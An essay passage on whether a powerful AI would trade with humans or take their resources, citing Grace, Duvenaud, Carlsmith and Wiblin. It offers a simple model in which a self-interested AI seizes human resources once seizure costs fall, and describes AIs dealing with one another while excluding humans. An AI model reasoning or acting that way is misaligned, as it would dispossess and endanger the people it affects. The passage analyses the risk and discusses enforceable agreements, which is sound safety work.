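People who doubt that a superhuman AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we need and we could just take it if they did. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this explanation is broadly wrong, and that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. If we could promise them a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, we would both gain. One commenter adds that we would gladly supply mosquitoes with stored blood if they agreed to stop biting us. An AI could talk to us, so it wouldn't face this obstacle.

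But we would make a deal with the mosquitoes because they can hurt us and we can't easily get rid of them. If we could eliminate them without any downside, many people would prefer that to a treaty. Another commenter argues more generally that the economic case for trade shows that both sides can gain by it, but not that the stronger side couldn't gain more by killing the weaker one and taking its property.

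Suppose that humans hold resources worth *W* to an AI, that seizing them would cost it *C*, and that dealing with humans peacefully would bring it *T*. If the AI cares only about its own gains, it will seize the resources when

*W* > *C* + *T*.

While humans still run the power stations and could fight back, *C* and *T* may be large. Both would shrink as the AI gained power. Duvenaud doubts that people will always be able to find paid work, even for very low wages, because employing them could be more trouble than it is worth. He compares such workers to 12-year-olds who offer to work for a dollar an hour. *W* might also rise as new technology creates better uses for land.

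Trade didn't protect Native Americans from European colonists, who took most of the land as they grew more powerful. One reader claimed that the two groups hadn't traded much, but another rightly replied that the trade in furs and deerskins was intensive and widespread, and that Native American wampum was for a time legal currency in Massachusetts.

Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's expectation that AI systems might make deals with one another and live in comparative harmony, while humans would have essentially nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith finds some details debatable but is sympathetic to the general point.

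Wiblin asked Duvenaud why machines with the whole universe available would bother to push people off the last part of the Earth. Duvenaud asked in reply who would promise to leave it alone. He imagined a monkey in a forest next to a growing city. A single government that valued monkeys could protect the forest, but without one, whoever lived next to the trees would have good reason to clear a few more. An AI that controlled everything could keep such a promise better than anyone, but it would have the least to gain by making it. Even a protected Earth would satisfy only people with satiable values, because to someone with resource-linear values it would be worth almost nothing compared with the galaxies.

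People would therefore do better to make an agreement while they still have something to withhold. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts possible. In one version Wiblin describes, all sides inspect an AI to confirm that it will enforce an agreed division of resources, and the AI keeps enforcing it even if one side becomes much stronger than the others. Duvenaud expects the ability to make such agreements to grow while humans lose their influence, and he doesn't know which will happen first. If humans lose their influence first, the machines may still reach an agreement, but it wouldn't include humans.
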